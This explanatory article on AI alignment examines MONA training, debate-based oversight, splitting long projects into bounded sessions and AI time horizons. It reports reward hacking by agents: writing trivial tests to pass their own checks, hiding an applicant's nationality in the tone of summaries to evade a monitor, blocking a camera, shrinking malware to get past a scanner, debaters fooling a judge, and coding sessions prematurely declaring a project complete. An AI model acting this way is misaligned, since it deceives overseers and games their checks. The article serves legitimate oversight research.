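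Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that learns to make money using a computer and discovers that it can send out ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner checks its outgoing code and penalizes malware. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the ransom comes in later. Under MONA, compressing the code would have to look good to the overseer at the time, and it has no reason to. This is true even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

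The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making its current step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking, and MONA does not address it. They consider it the smaller problem because a single step gives an agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer and has less effect on the world. The theorem also covers only what the objective rewards, so, as with any myopic training, the model could still learn a longer-term goal that nobody intended.

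### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to make multi-step reward hacking easy to see. In the two settings with language models, both methods used the same rewards for each step. The only difference was whether training passed the second step's reward back to the first.

In the coding experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

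After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It scored well on its own tests but badly on good tests the researchers had withheld. The MONA agent got no extra reward in the first step for making the second easier, and it learned to write varied tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the withheld tests.

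In the second experiment, the agent summarized a loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept the application. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses did so 70 percent of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it in the summary.

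The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one case, a Welsh applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, which the agent described as "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the agent wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's, which was about the best possible without using nationality.

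The monitor did not make the agent hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, because the researchers wanted the agent to push in only one. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. A one-step agent, given approval based on how well an ideal agent would do from each position, pushed in one box as intended. In another version, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to stop.

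These results show that the mechanism works, but the tasks were very different from a project that lasts for months. The episodes with language models had only two steps. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers based the approval on a perfect solution they had already computed, and nobody can compute one for a new drug or a new company. In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in auctions. The ordinary agents never settled on a lasting scheme to rig the auctions, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

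### When the overseer is wrong

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers also made the overseer worse by adding random errors to its approval. With large errors, the one-step agent became less reliable, and the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. The researchers could still find a horizon at which it performed strongly without blocking the camera. An agent that received no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval.

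The approval in the language model experiments was also crude. The model that rated the tests did not account for coverage, and the loan monitor checked only for nationality. Still, random errors and missing criteria are less of a problem than an overseer who consistently prefers the wrong thing, like the one who overvalued showy groundwork in the 20-week project.

### From prediction to results

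An overseer could avoid many mistakes by checking what a step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried a cautious version of this in the loan experiment. They gave the agent's summary to a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, and scored the summary by the copy's loan decision. This stopped the agent from cooperating with its later self. But the hack came back when the agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen copy.

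They describe six ways of arriving at approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Methods further down the list base approval more on results, which should generally raise both measured reward and the risk that the agent learns strategies nobody understands.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this step | Rejects steps that would help only someone more capable |
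| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Misses good steps whose value they can't see |
| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | The predictor may favour a hack that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and looks at the result | The agent may steer them into completing a hack |
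| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and scores steps as ordinary training would | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the best choice will often be the overseer's own prediction of how useful a step will be, which they used in their main experiments. A prediction market doesn't wait for results either, but it can still lead the overseer to approve a step for reasons the overseer doesn't know. In the loan example, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary.

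Overseers of long projects will also want to learn from earlier ones. They can do this without using the current project's results, but it can still bring in the same problem more slowly. If agents inflated the sales figures in ten earlier projects and nobody noticed, an overseer who studies those projects will learn to approve the steps that led to the inflated figures.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval with approval from programs that had to learn it. One program predicted whether a step belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to the hack, and the agent's reward was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of runs. In the data released by the original researchers, agents trained with perfect approval did the task as intended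 in 99.9 percent of runs, while ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 percent.

Heath's result is weak evidence because the agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and may not have had time to learn. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. No published work appears to test MONA on an agent doing realistic work over hours or days.

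### How far ahead, and how large a step

Developers don't have to choose between one step and the whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues describe M-step myopia, in which the agent maximizes

immediate rewards over the next M steps + the overseer's approval at the end of them.

A larger M means that more foresight comes from actual rewards and less from the overseer. Unlike discounting, M sets a sharp cutoff. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made the hack more common. In versions of the grid where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could safely have a longer horizon. In real work, developers won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they will have to guess cautiously.

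A longer horizon doesn't always improve an agent's performance. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a one-step agent gets a total reward of 91 and a two-step agent gets −91. This can happen if one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. The one-step agent picks the better path by luck. An agent can find a long reward hack in the same way, if preparing for the hack happens to be rewarded within the agent's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but it prevents them from proving that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hacks.

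The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. A step could be one click, one reply in a conversation or a day's work. MONA doesn't prevent hacking within a step, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm. For an agent that uses a computer, Farquhar and colleagues suggest steps of perhaps 100 small actions, such as clicks. They warn that the safe size may be much smaller for strongly superhuman agents, and nobody knows how small.

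The length of each step determines how much overseeing a long project needs. A year of work contains about 2,000 working hours. If a step is an hour, the overseer has to judge at most 2,000 steps, or a sample of them, and can spend a while on each. If only a minute's work is safe to judge at once, there are 120,000 steps, and most of them will look equally reasonable. Smaller steps are easier to check for harm, but it is harder to tell what each one contributes to the project.

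### Doing better than the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. The MONA agent won't learn strategies that people can't understand, whether harmful or brilliant. The researchers accept that MONA would make AlphaGo's 37th move difficult or impossible to find.

The MONA paper also argues that a MONA agent can do better than the people who oversee it. Its theorem assumes that approval equals the reward an expert could expect by taking over after the agent's action. Under this assumption, an agent that maximizes immediate reward plus approval does at least as well as the expert from every state, and may do better.

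For example, suppose that an engineer working alone would finish a project worth 60 points. The agent considers three first steps:

- The engineer's usual step, after which the engineer would still reach 60.
- A step that the engineer would not have thought of, after which the engineer would reach 70.
- A strange step, after which the engineer would reach only 40 but a superhuman agent could reach 100.

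The agent takes the step worth 70. Next time it may find one that raises the engineer's prospects to 75, and so on, so it can end up well above 60 without the engineer having to invent anything. But it doesn't take the strange step, even if it could have earned 100, because the approval is based on the engineer doing the rest.

The theorem assumes that the overseer knows these numbers. If each estimate can be wrong by half a point in either direction, the agent may choose a step that is actually worth one point less than the engineer's own choice. Over 20 steps, it could finish as much as 20 points below the engineer. That is the worst case, and small random errors will often cancel out. They are less likely to cancel if the agent is much more capable than the overseer, because an agent that can think of thousands of possible steps will tend to pick the ones the overseer overrates most.

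None of the three experiments tests whether an overseer can supply the foresight. In the coding experiment, the agent and the overseer were the same model, but only the agent was instructed to be a bad programmer, which gave the overseer an advantage. Part of the reward also came from running the code. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a perfect solution.

An agent whose overseer is an ordinary person can still be superhuman in some ways. It can work faster and on a larger scale, and it can think of a new strategy and explain why it should succeed. That would be enough for projects that mostly need a great deal of competent work, though not for one that depends on a step whose value the agent can see but can't explain to anyone.

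### Keeping the overseer ahead

Amplification and debate give the overseer AI help with hard judgments, and are supposed to keep the overseer ahead of the agent as it improves. A MONA overseer could use either to decide how useful a step is.

Letting the agent explain its own step is a weaker arrangement. Researchers call this consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely.

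In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Their five experiments with people had 507 participants in all. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a consultant made no significant difference. Groups of people using weighted votes improved from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

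These are real gains, but a person who guessed would be right half the time. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the critic made the judge significantly more accurate than a consultant did. The judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, which matters for training because each such acceptance rewards a mistake. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so the overseer may not need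 a long debate.

In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. This pattern is tentative because there were only five pairs, but it suggests that an overseer gains from AI help only if the helper knows more than the overseer and the overseer can check what it says.

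Keeping up with a much stronger agent looks harder. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often a series of overseers would succeed if each one helped to check a more capable system. When the gap in general ability was 400 Elo points, enough for the stronger player in chess to expect about 10 points out of 11, the success rate was 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for three other oversight games. All the rates fell further for stronger systems.

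Debaters trained against an AI judge also have a reason to exploit it. Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026. One found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. The other found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to fool the judge.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that existing oversight methods mainly deal with single exchanges, and proposes one for agents that act over many steps. Its overseers only flag actions that differ a lot from a cautious default, so they don't have to agree on the best action. The method can hold the rate of bad outcomes to a chosen level. That could limit bad outcomes in a long project, but it wouldn't show the agent which steps move the project forward.

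Debate also works best when the judge can check what the debaters say. For example, a critic can show that a program fails on a particular input, and the judge can run it to confirm. If two AI systems disagree about whether customers will still want a product in two years, neither can give the judge a test like that, and the judge may learn little more than which forecast sounds better.

### Rewarding steps in language models

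Developers of language models have a longer record of judging individual steps, mostly in mathematics. They call a reward for the final answer an outcome reward and a reward for intermediate steps a process reward. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Uesato and colleagues suggested in 2022 that supervising the steps might catch errors that outcome rewards miss. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that supervising steps worked significantly better than supervising only final answers on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. But this took 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, according to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026).

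A step in a mathematical solution is usually right or wrong when it is written, so judging it takes little foresight. *FindTheFlaws* calls it an open question whether the benefit carries over to fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process rewards for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and dropped them. Its researchers said that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to check, and that using a model to score them invites reward hacking. They trained R1's reasoning mainly on whether its final answers were right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly says that outcome rewards are easy to produce when a computer can check the answer, while process rewards give more information about what went wrong but are harder to collect and easier to exploit if developers get them wrong.

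Little of this work tests MONA, because rewarding steps doesn't make an agent myopic. Most developers who reward steps still let training credit earlier steps for later rewards. The ordinary agents in the coding and loan experiments also received rewards at every step and still learned to hack.

Theory gives some support to both kinds of reward. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps as tasks get longer, if the data covers enough of the possible situations. Process rewards therefore have a smaller advantage than many people assumed, although a polynomial factor can still be large for a project with thousands of steps. The paper also proves that any policy can be used to build a good process reward, by measuring how much better each action is than what that policy would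 usually do. Similarly, in MONA's argument, the engineer doesn't need to be the best to be a useful standard.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that maximizing process rewards guarantees the best final outcome only if every action with the highest process reward is also best for the outcome. The guarantee fails even if a worse action only ties for the highest reward. This condition is demanding for an overseer who has to choose between a thousand reasonable-looking steps, a situation Byrnes worried about.

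Many developers now get process rewards from outcomes. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes several methods that run a model many times from the same point and reward a step according to how often it leads to success. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents by scoring each step on what happened next and adding the reward for the final outcome, and reports that the step scores help on long tasks. Such methods are near the end of Farquhar and colleagues' scale where the agent learns from results and the protection against hacking mostly disappears.

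Outcome rewards alone can fail when an agent almost never succeeds. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure on extremely hard mathematics problems. Models improved when they also earned reward for completing parts of a solution, which the researchers identified by comparing each attempt with one reference solution. A company starting a new kind of three-year project has no reference solution and can't run the project a hundred times from the same point. Its overseer would have to judge each step by predicting where it will lead, as MONA requires.

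## Whether long tasks survive being cut into bounded pieces

Even if an overseer judges each step well, a chain of bounded agents still has to divide the project into pieces and pass each one on through files and notes. Researchers first tried this with people, before language models were capable enough to take part.

### Ten minutes each

In 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay, in which participants took turns working on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each person worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and left, and the next person continued from the notes and the code. One puzzle on the site asks for the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. Someone who doesn't know how to begin may make no progress in ten minutes but still solve it in an afternoon.

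Ought (2018) reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles. They solved 4.

This result is weaker evidence about dividing work than it seems. The participants spent about 47 hours in total, an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, per puzzle. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and Ought reported no comparison with people who worked alone for the same total time. In a comment on *Solving math problems by relay*, a later write-up, the organizer said there was not much to conclude about the larger question. The choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the failures.

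The experiment is more useful as a record of what goes wrong at hand-offs. It took participants several turns to learn to leave the puzzle in a better state for the next person instead of racing for the answer. They couldn't be sure a stranger's code was correct, and earlier participants had introduced bugs. One participant compared the relay to returning to their own abandoned project. Without good notes on what to do next, a person spends much of the turn working out what has already happened.

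Three habits seemed to help. Participants spent part of their turn simplifying the information for the next person, wrote tests for finished parts, and kept a task list with good next steps marked. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about the best strategies, but developers of coding agents have since adopted all three.

### Small questions

Ought used the term "factored cognition" for solving a hard problem by dividing it into small questions, each answered by someone who sees little of the rest. A second experiment, Mosaic, tested this directly in seven one-hour sessions. Groups of 7 to 10 people from OpenAI and similar organizations worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece.

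Questions that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so dividing the work made it take at least six times as long. The groups finished only a few questions within the hour. Ought expected them to become reliable with more practice and time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The time limits also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

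Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces because tasks of any interesting complexity needed extremely large trees of questions. Ought asked people to evaluate experts' work in pieces instead, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Evaluating work is also closer to what the overseer of a bounded agent has to do.

Ought (2020) ran an evaluation experiment using short arguments about movie reviews. Each argument had a main claim, sometimes with smaller claims beneath it, and quotations for and against. A judge saw only one step of the argument and did not see the review. Judges exposed some false claims by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid, even in arguments of five steps or fewer. Ought called the method brittle in its current form. In a comment on *Update on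 Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the researcher Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether there were any later ones.

### Whether every problem divides

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized this approach, which he called problem factorization. He accepted that some work divides well, such as manufacturing on a production line or in a competitive market with many interchangeable products. But he argued that people can't divide problems in general. Solving AI alignment this way would require dividing it into subproblems, then dividing those, and so on, and a single subproblem that nobody can divide may stop the project.

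Wentworth also thought the failures of human organizations were good evidence about hierarchies of AI workers. Critics asked why an ideal hierarchy should have the problems of a real company. He answered that the workers in nearly all such proposals imitate people, so he expected the same problems.

Defenders of factorization replied that nobody had expected a small group with no special tools to solve hard textbook exercises in short turns. Their proposals relied on much larger trees of questions and on software that would automate some of the dividing and reuse successful strategies. They also said Ought had deliberately chosen tests where success would be impressive, and that failure was therefore less informative.

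Another participant narrowed the disagreement to whether a group of 100 people can match what one person does in a month when no member does a large share of the work. Without that condition, the group can always match it, because one member can do the work alone while the others wait. Examples of divisible or indivisible problems don't settle the question, since both clearly exist.

Bounded agents have an easier task than Ought's participants did, because their pieces can be larger. An episode might last an hour or a day, and a modern language model starts with a great deal of information about most subjects. An indivisible piece is a problem only if it doesn't fit inside one episode. Wentworth's objection still applies to pieces that don't fit, such as research that depends on an idea that comes only after a year with the same data.

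### How errors add up

Even a project that divides neatly into pieces can fail because one piece is wrong. If a project has 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the result, it has about a 37 percent chance of success (0.999^1000). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

Voting can greatly raise the chance of success. Suppose three agents do each step separately, each with 99.9 percent reliability, and the majority answer wins. If their errors are independent, at least two of them go wrong on the same step only about 3 times in a million. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of success rises from 37 percent to about 99.7 percent, but the task takes three times as much computation.

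Voting depends on the agents making their mistakes independently. If the three agents share one mistake in ten, because the same wording confuses all of them, the chance of success falls to about 90 percent. If they share every mistake, voting doesn't help. Copies of the same model have the same training, so they are likely to share some mistakes.

Voting also needs small pieces, because it relies on agents giving the same answer. They can easily do so when choosing the next move in a game, but two agents who each write a whole program almost never produce the same text. For larger pieces, developers need some other check, such as running the program. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable, a test catches 99 percent of the mistakes, and an agent then redoes each faulty step correctly, then about 1 step in 100,000 still contains a mistake. A chain of 1,000 such steps succeeds about 99 percent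 of the time.

These calculations overstate the risk of failure when mistakes can be fixed later. In week nine, a programmer can often fix a bug introduced in week two. But they understate the risk when the plan itself is bad. If the plan is to build a product that nobody wants, the project will fail even if a thousand agents each do their step correctly, pass every test and agree with one another.

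### A million steps without a mistake

The most extreme test of dividing work used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. In 2025, language models that tried to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks, then failed almost completely as the number grew.

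Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, for each move. Each call received only a written strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned its move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call.

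MAKER kept asking for answers to each step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the correct answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

Applying this to all 1,048,575 moves gives the chance that the system makes no mistake at all:

| Lead needed to win the vote (k) | 1 error in 1,000 answers | 1 error in 100 answers |
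|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 | 35% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | More than 99.99% | 99% |

The lead in votes the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task takes only slightly more computation per step. Larger pieces take far more. If an agent makes 1 error in 100 steps and does 1,000 steps between votes, it rarely gets them all right, and the formula in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives a roughly 23,000-fold increase in computation per step.

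Meyerson and colleagues required the winning answer to lead by three votes. They discarded any answer that was very long or had the wrong format, because they had noticed that a model's answers tend to run long when its reasoning is confused. Discarding these answers barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong. A few steps were still unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system finished without an error.

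MAKER is strong evidence that a chain of model calls can be far more reliable than the individual calls, but weak evidence about foresight. The prompt supplied a strategy that gives the right move at every step, so an agent could follow it without knowing why the move helps. The hand-offs also lost nothing important, because the position of the disks is all the next agent needs to know about the past. Meyerson and colleagues designed the test this way to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with one. They leave coming up with plans to future work, though they report promising early results with a version that breaks large multiplication problems into smaller ones by itself.

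Sinha, Arun and colleagues had already studied execution separately in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models both the plan and the facts needed for each step, but accuracy still fell as a task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. They also pointed out that small improvements in accuracy at each step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 693.

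Starting each step fresh prevents an agent's old mistakes from distracting it, but also removes the history that might help the agent notice a mistake. *LEAD* (2026) tested such isolated steps on the Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, and found what it calls a "no-recovery bottleneck". If most answers to one difficult step are wrong in the same way, voting among them selects the wrong answer, and the next agent receives the resulting position as if it were correct.

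### Software projects in sessions

Developers of coding agents have had to divide long projects whether or not they care about myopia, because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and a large project soon exceeds it. They usually split the work into a series of sessions connected by files and written notes.

In November 2025 Anthropic described what went wrong when it asked Claude to build a copy of a chat website over a series of bounded sessions. Early sessions tried to do everything at once, ran out of context and left half-finished features with no explanation. Later sessions saw that much had already been built and declared the project complete. To address this, Anthropic had the first session write a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. Each later session read the progress notes, chose one feature, tested it in a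 browser as a user would, and saved its work with a note for the next session. Such notes also carry goals between sessions, which has consequences for safety.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran a larger project in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Each copy chose its own next task and claimed it by writing a small file, so that no other copy would take it. The resulting compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

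Carlini didn't write the compiler's code, but he put a lot of work into the tests the agents used to check their progress. The project nearly stalled when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it was effectively one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve a file the new compiler had compiled, so different agents could look for different bugs.

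The task could be divided again only because a correct compiler already existed to compare against. The new compiler still relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and it produced slow code. By the end, new features often broke old ones.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported an even larger experiment in January 2026. Its agents spent about a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. In Cursor's first design, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. They held on to tasks for too long, so 20 agents progressed at the speed of two or three, and they avoided difficult work. Cursor then separated planners, which explored the project and created tasks, from workers, which each finished one task and ignored the rest. This worked much better, though Cursor still had to restart agents regularly to stop them from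 drifting.

The number of lines shows that many agents can keep working on the same project, but it is weak evidence of the product's quality. Outside developers who tried to compile the browser's published code soon after the announcement had trouble doing so, and pointed out that it relied on existing libraries for some important parts.

### Sessions against a single run

Few developers have compared dividing a task with doing it in a single long run. The clearest comparison is on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where single runs failed beyond about six disks and MAKER, which divides the work, solved it with 20. But the puzzle doesn't require a language model, since a short conventional program can also solve it.

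In March 2026, Anthropic published a more practical comparison, in which it asked AI agents to build a program for making simple video games. One agent working alone took 20 minutes and cost $9, but the games in its program didn't respond to the player. A system with a planner, a builder and a separate tester, which divided the work into short stages, took six hours and cost $200, and its games could be played. The second system cost more than 20 times as much, so the extra work and the separate tester may explain the difference just as well as the division into stages.

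Later in the same work, however, Anthropic removed the short stages when a better model, Claude Opus 4.6, became available. The builder then worked continuously for more than two hours without losing track. If this pattern continues, dividing the work may help performance less as models improve, and developers would then need a safety reason to keep doing it.

None of these projects tested myopic agents. The sessions limited what a model could see at once, but not the rewards it was trained on. Developers often train today's models on long tasks and reward the final outcome, so a model may bring habits from that training into a ten-minute session. It may write good notes, for example, because earlier training rewarded work that became useful many steps later. The projects are therefore evidence that the work can be divided, but they don't show that an agent trained only on short-term approval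 would do its share equally well.

The overseer would also have to reward the agent for leaving clear notes, because an agent that gains nothing after its session has no reason of its own to leave them. The participants in Relay were likewise more interested at first in solving the puzzle than in helping the next person. The overseer can provide that incentive by scoring the notes before the next session starts, perhaps by asking a fresh copy of the model to explain from the notes what it should do next.

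### What a single agent can do

Chains also have to compete with single agents, which are improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this improvement with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the agent may work much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

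If that rate continued, a single agent would have an even chance of completing a three-month project (about 520 working hours) some 15 months after METR's report, and a one-year project a little under two years after it. Nobody knows whether the trend will hold for tasks that long, but if a design needs five years to make chains of bounded episodes work, it would have to compete with single agents much more capable than today's.

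The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines an earlier set of roughly 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and reports that the estimates could often be off by a factor of two in either direction because of which tasks were included. The trend looks firmer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were consistently too high or too low.

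A 50 percent chance of success is also low for one task in a long series. If ten 27-hour tasks must succeed in a row at that rate, the whole series succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. But if someone can recognize each failure and rerun that task, the series almost always finishes, after about 20 task runs on average. Reliable checks therefore help a long series more than a moderate improvement in the agent would.

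In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used METR's data to compare 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. This suggests that cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces could make it much easier for an agent, while cutting those into two-minute pieces would help little and add many hand-offs. But a half-hour piece of a larger project usually comes with more to read than METR's short tasks, which are self-contained.

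Single agents have more trouble with real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google have observed in internal use with those that METR-style tests would imply for the same models. At an 80 percent success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the implied figures from a general index of AI ability, so the ratios are rough. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than tasks that a computer can score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

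Models seem particularly weak at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

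Far-sighted training may therefore have less of an advantage on slow, vague projects. But the steps of those projects are the hardest for an overseer to judge, so far-sighted agents and agents that optimize only within bounded episodes may both do badly.

### Which projects divide

In these experiments, success in splitting a long task depended on whether someone already knew a procedure for it, whether anyone could check the parts separately, and whether a short note could hold what the next worker needed to know.

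| Work | Known procedure | Checkable parts | Enough context in a note | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks | Yes | Yes, by voting | Yes | More than a million correct moves |
| C compiler | Mostly | Yes, with tests and an existing compiler | Mostly | Working compiler with gaps |
| Project Euler puzzles by relay | No | Some, if participants wrote tests | Partly | 4 of 40 solved |
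| Judging arguments about movie reviews | No | Partly, since judges disagreed | Often not | Some false claims found |

Some parts of a project are easier to hand over than others. In drug development, a laboratory can hand over a standard toxicity test with a page of instructions, and another laboratory can repeat it. But deciding which biological process to target may depend on years of failed experiments that nobody wrote up. Drexler's bounded AI services would fit work like the toxicity test well. For work like choosing a target, people would have to write down much more of what they know, or give one agent enough time to read everything and think it through.

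More capable agents can fit larger indivisible pieces of work into a short episode. But if an agent does a month of human reasoning in a few hours, the overseer has to judge all of that reasoning at once, with no smaller steps to check along the way.

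## How far-sighted optimization can return in a chain of episodes

A developer can split a project into short episodes, reward agents in each episode only for its results, and still end up with a system that optimizes for distant outcomes. This may be harmless if an overseer understands and approves every step. It is dangerous if later results start to shape the agents' behavior without the overseer noticing, or if an agent acquires a long-term goal of its own. Either can happen even if every episode's reward is limited as the developer intended.

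### Selection by later results

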